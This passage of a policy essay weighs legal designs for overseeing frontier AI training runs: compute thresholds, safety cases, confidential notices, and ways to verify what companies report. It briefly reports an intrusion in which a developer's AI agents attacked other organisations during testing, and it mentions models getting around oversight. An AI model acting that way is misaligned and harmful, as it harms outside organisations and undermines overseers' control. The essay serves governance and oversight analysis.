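It is hard to say when ordinary work begins, so a law might instead allow a limited amount of use before the assessment. Kwon and Casper's suggested limit on cumulative inference compute (the operations a company uses to run the model) would work this way. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a token takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, as it would in a dense model with a trillion parameters. The company could then generate 500 billion tokens. Two thousand engineers each using five million tokens a day would reach the limit in 50 days, while twenty researchers at the same rate would take nearly 14 years.

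But a large safety test would use up the allowance quickly. A thousand agents each using 20 million tokens a day would exhaust it in 25 days. If the law did not count tests, officials would again have to distinguish tests from work.

An assessment also loses value as the model's surroundings change. Kwon and Casper note that an in-house system may call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs. No single checkpoint shows the combined risk. A rule requiring risk reports on staff use, as IAPS proposed, might not have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

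### A safety case before training

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions to develop AI systems as well as decisions to deploy them.

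On 28 September 2026, two months after it discovered its part in the intrusion, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the process. The safety case covers how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. Someone from another team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time.

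The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They would therefore not apply to a model in pre-training, however long or large the run, until OpenAI began reinforcement learning on it. They also don't cover how staff later use the model, which OpenAI handles through separate stage reviews.

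This is the most expensive of the designs, and the developer pays for it. After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If half of Run C's chip time was used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, and the company monitored all of it, the monitoring would add $28 million to the run's cost.

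A safety case can simply be wrong. The company writes the first version before the model exists, so it must argue from smaller runs and earlier models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI's complexity makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the list but doubts that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants companies to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

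According to 卜, the documents under the guidelines go to the company's own oversight bodies and to auditors. A government would learn nothing from the documents unless a law also required the company to file them or a summary.

### The designs applied to Runs A, B and C

The table assumes a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for designs that need one, and a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In the second row, it assumes that the legal duty begins at training. It also assumes that the safety-case rule covers all large training runs, which is broader than OpenAI's proposal.

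| Design | Run A: 10^24, an experiment | Run B: 3 × 10^25, a shelved prototype | Run C: 2 × 10^26, six months of staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large run | None | None | Due before training starts |
| Research exemption with an upper limit | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt, even if the company shelves it |
| Duties based on company spending | General procedures apply; no report on the run | As for Run A | As for Run A, unless the law asks for a list of models |
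| Duties based on the model's work | None | None | Report when engineers begin to build AI systems with it |
| Assessment before staff use | None | None while it stays shelved | Due in late April, before engineers get access |
| Safety case before training | None | None | Due before training and updated during it |

If the threshold were 10^25, Run B would also need a notice and a safety case, and would lose its research exemption. The notice would take little work, but the safety case might take longer to write and review than the nine days of training.

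### A number or a judgement

Applying a compute threshold takes little judgement, so two officials with the same records should reach the same answer. A functional test needs more judgement but fits the risk better, as two changes to Run C show.

Suppose the company distils the model from Run C into a small one, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and lets the small model change code on the company's training systems. A functional test would cover the small model, which becomes dangerous when it gets this access, but a compute threshold would not, because the model is below every advanced threshold. Now suppose the company shelves the model from Run C and protects it badly. The main danger is then theft, which a functional test does not cover. A compute threshold would have brought the model to the authority's attention before it existed.

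An inspector can check whether a company has underreported its compute by comparing the figure with the number of chips and the time they ran. But to check a claim that a model doesn't "materially shape" the company's research, the inspector has to decide what that phrase means. If a model proposes a third of the experiments and a researcher approves each one, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether that counts.

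The compute figure becomes less useful over time, though. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), while pre-training drove progress, regulators could track which companies were scaling up by following their chips and energy, and could roughly predict a model's capability from the size of its training run. Those predictions get worse as more of the improvement comes from other methods.

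Lawmakers have tried to fix compute thresholds by adding a second criterion. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute. The cost criterion was added because critics expected cheaper chips to bring ordinary models over the compute threshold. A run of that size, estimated earlier at $140 million, would no longer have been covered after a 30% fall in prices. King would let the federal official in the FRONTIER Act lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on recognised tests of dangerous abilities. Test scores measure risk more directly than compute does, but they come after training, and a company could avoid being covered by not running the tests.

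Officials could use both by first filtering runs by compute, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and other defenses of thresholds suggest. They would learn from a notice that Run C exists, then ask what staff do with the model and which smaller models the company has made from it.

### What a confidential notice could contain

A notice needs only enough detail for an official to know that the run exists and what to ask next. The company might write the following about Run C.

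| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned compute | About 2 × 10^26 operations, from 1 March to late April, including later training and private synthetic data. Estimated from the chips and time booked. |
| Purpose | To test a new training method. No decision yet on whether to release the model. |
| Security | The name of the person responsible, the security standard that protects the parameters, whether the model can reach the internet during training or tests, and who can stop the run. |
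| Intended internal use | None until the first tests are complete. After that, perhaps writing code. No plans yet to let it change live systems, write training data or help train another model. |

The company would send a short update if the run grew by more than half, if it changed its plans for using the model, and when it released, shelved or deleted the model. Over a year, the notices and updates from all developers would form a list of large runs and what became of them, which no authority now has.

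The entry on internet access is there because of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, so an official who read that another company allowed such access would have a good reason to call that company.

The most serious objection to the security entry is that a description of a company's defences would help anyone trying to get past them. The entry therefore gives a standard and a name but no technical details, which officials could read on the company's premises if they needed them. The planned compute would mainly interest competitors, and the company could give a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26, if the authority only wants to count runs. The authority could also keep the notices on a system with no outside connection. These steps would make a leak less harmful but can't rule one out.

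Changes of plan are easier to deal with. The company would state its intentions as of the day it reports, and could answer "undecided". Changing course would not be an offence as long as the company sent an update. A cautious lawyer may put "undecided" under every heading about plans, but officials would still have the run's size, its dates and a contact.

The notice requirement also shouldn't become a permit requirement. If a company could start training as soon as it sent the notice, an official who disliked the project would have no application to refuse. A government with emergency powers could still use the list of notices to choose targets, and no wording in the notice can prevent that.

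### Checking what companies report

Regulators currently depend on companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found no independent technical way to confirm that a compute figure is right or that a company has disclosed every relevant run. It rates possible verification methods from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table uses its ratings for methods based on data centres, power and chips.

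| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Developer registers | Which companies accept that a law covers them | New York and Illinois start in January 2027 |
| Data-centre operators' records | How many chips a customer used and for how long | Deployable at a single provider |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is behind a large order | Near-term; hard to coordinate between providers |
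| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are probably training AI | Deployable if the operator and customer cooperate |
| Power readings | That a site is doing a lot of computing | Deployable for rough detection |
| Meters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research and development |
| Audits | Whether records and practice match what the company promised | Illinois requires them from 2028 |
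| Embedded evaluators | What staff plan and do from day to day | OpenAI was still finalising contracts in October 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | What the company left out | Possible now, but nobody can schedule it |

None of these methods shows by itself what a run was for.

Data-centre operators already keep billing records that can help check a developer's report. Suppose the company behind Run C rents its cluster and reports only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. The operator's records show 100,000 chips in use for 58 days, which at peak speed would have performed 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company's figure implies that the chips ran at only 18% of their peak. This is possible, since some developers may do no better, but it is low enough for an inspector to ask for the training logs.

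Operators could also send warnings themselves. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which operators add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A warning at half the threshold would come after about 35 million, or two weeks on the full cluster. But if the company split the work equally among three operators, each would see about 23 million and none would send a warning. And if the company owned its data centres, it would be both the operator and the developer.

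Governments have begun to ask more of data-centre operators. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have covered computing providers as well as AI developers, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024). In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export rule aimed mainly at keeping Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

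The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the rule requires a licence for computing power above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, 750 of these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The government therefore expects operators to know their customers at a much smaller scale than any large training run. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Both measures could make it easier to ask about training runs, though neither requires anyone to report one.

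Software can sometimes distinguish training from other computing work by analyzing patterns of power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against a customer who tries to disguise training as something else.

Power readings are cruder. Training BLOOM, an older language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. If each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the cluster uses about 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, nearly a thousand times as much. That would be hard to hide from the electricity company. But the reading would look much the same whether the cluster spent a month on one run of 10^26 FLOP or on a hundred copies of Run A, and some scientific simulations also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study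 of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

A meter on each chip would count the operations directly. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has counters for operations, but its makers designed them to help engineers find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a reliable meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. He thinks the meter should be designed to reveal tampering rather than to be unbreakable. Even a perfect meter would not show which model the operations were used for, so an inspector would still need the company's logs to confirm that all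 the operations went into Run C.

People with access to the company can learn more about a run's purpose. An auditor can compare a notice with project plans, budgets and minutes from before the run, although the company wrote all of them. Following OpenAI's guidelines would make this easier, because they call for storing records of agents' activity where nobody can edit them. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company over a long period, can also notice when a research model starts doing ordinary work.

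Independence is the licensed verifiers' weakness, because the largest developers would choose their own under the FRONTIER Act. King expects competition to reward good work, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or careless work. A developer might still prefer a verifier that asks fewer questions. The bill partly addresses this by requiring yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

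Employees may know about a problem before anyone else, but reporting it doesn't guarantee action. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the executives ignored them. Months after the warning, the company's agents attacked other organisations. The warning stayed inside the company until journalists saw the emails.

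In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right, but the researchers' worry could be justified even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees don't know the details either.

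### How much to require

Supporters of lighter rules can also support reporting. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, partly because governments may regulate badly. They still want the government to see more of how companies automate AI research, but through measures that impose little burden even if the feared risks never appear, don't put careful companies at a disadvantage, and don't create an agency someone could misuse. A short notice would probably meet those conditions, but a safety case that needed government approval probably wouldn't.

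Ball and Ramakrishnan's position is less clear. They would drop compute thresholds as the trigger, but a spending trigger could lead to light duties or very strict ones. They also want regulation to produce evidence about risks before the risks are obvious, and they point out that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training. Those are good reasons to ask a covered company about its training runs, even if the law covers it for reasons unrelated to compute.

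Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. It could do so only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and justify it later at a hearing.

Some argue that information isn't enough. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Voluntary coverage is also limited in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the laws in California and Europe. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models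 it has released, but it assesses models in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would ask whether the expected benefits of the largest developers' models outweigh their catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that many people would reject.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a company-based alternative in which every frontier developer would have to obey a self-regulatory body. The body's rules would have the force of law, and a company could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Industry experts might write better rules than officials, but they might also favor their employers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body won't be able to make developers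 that don't join report anything unless a law gives it authority.
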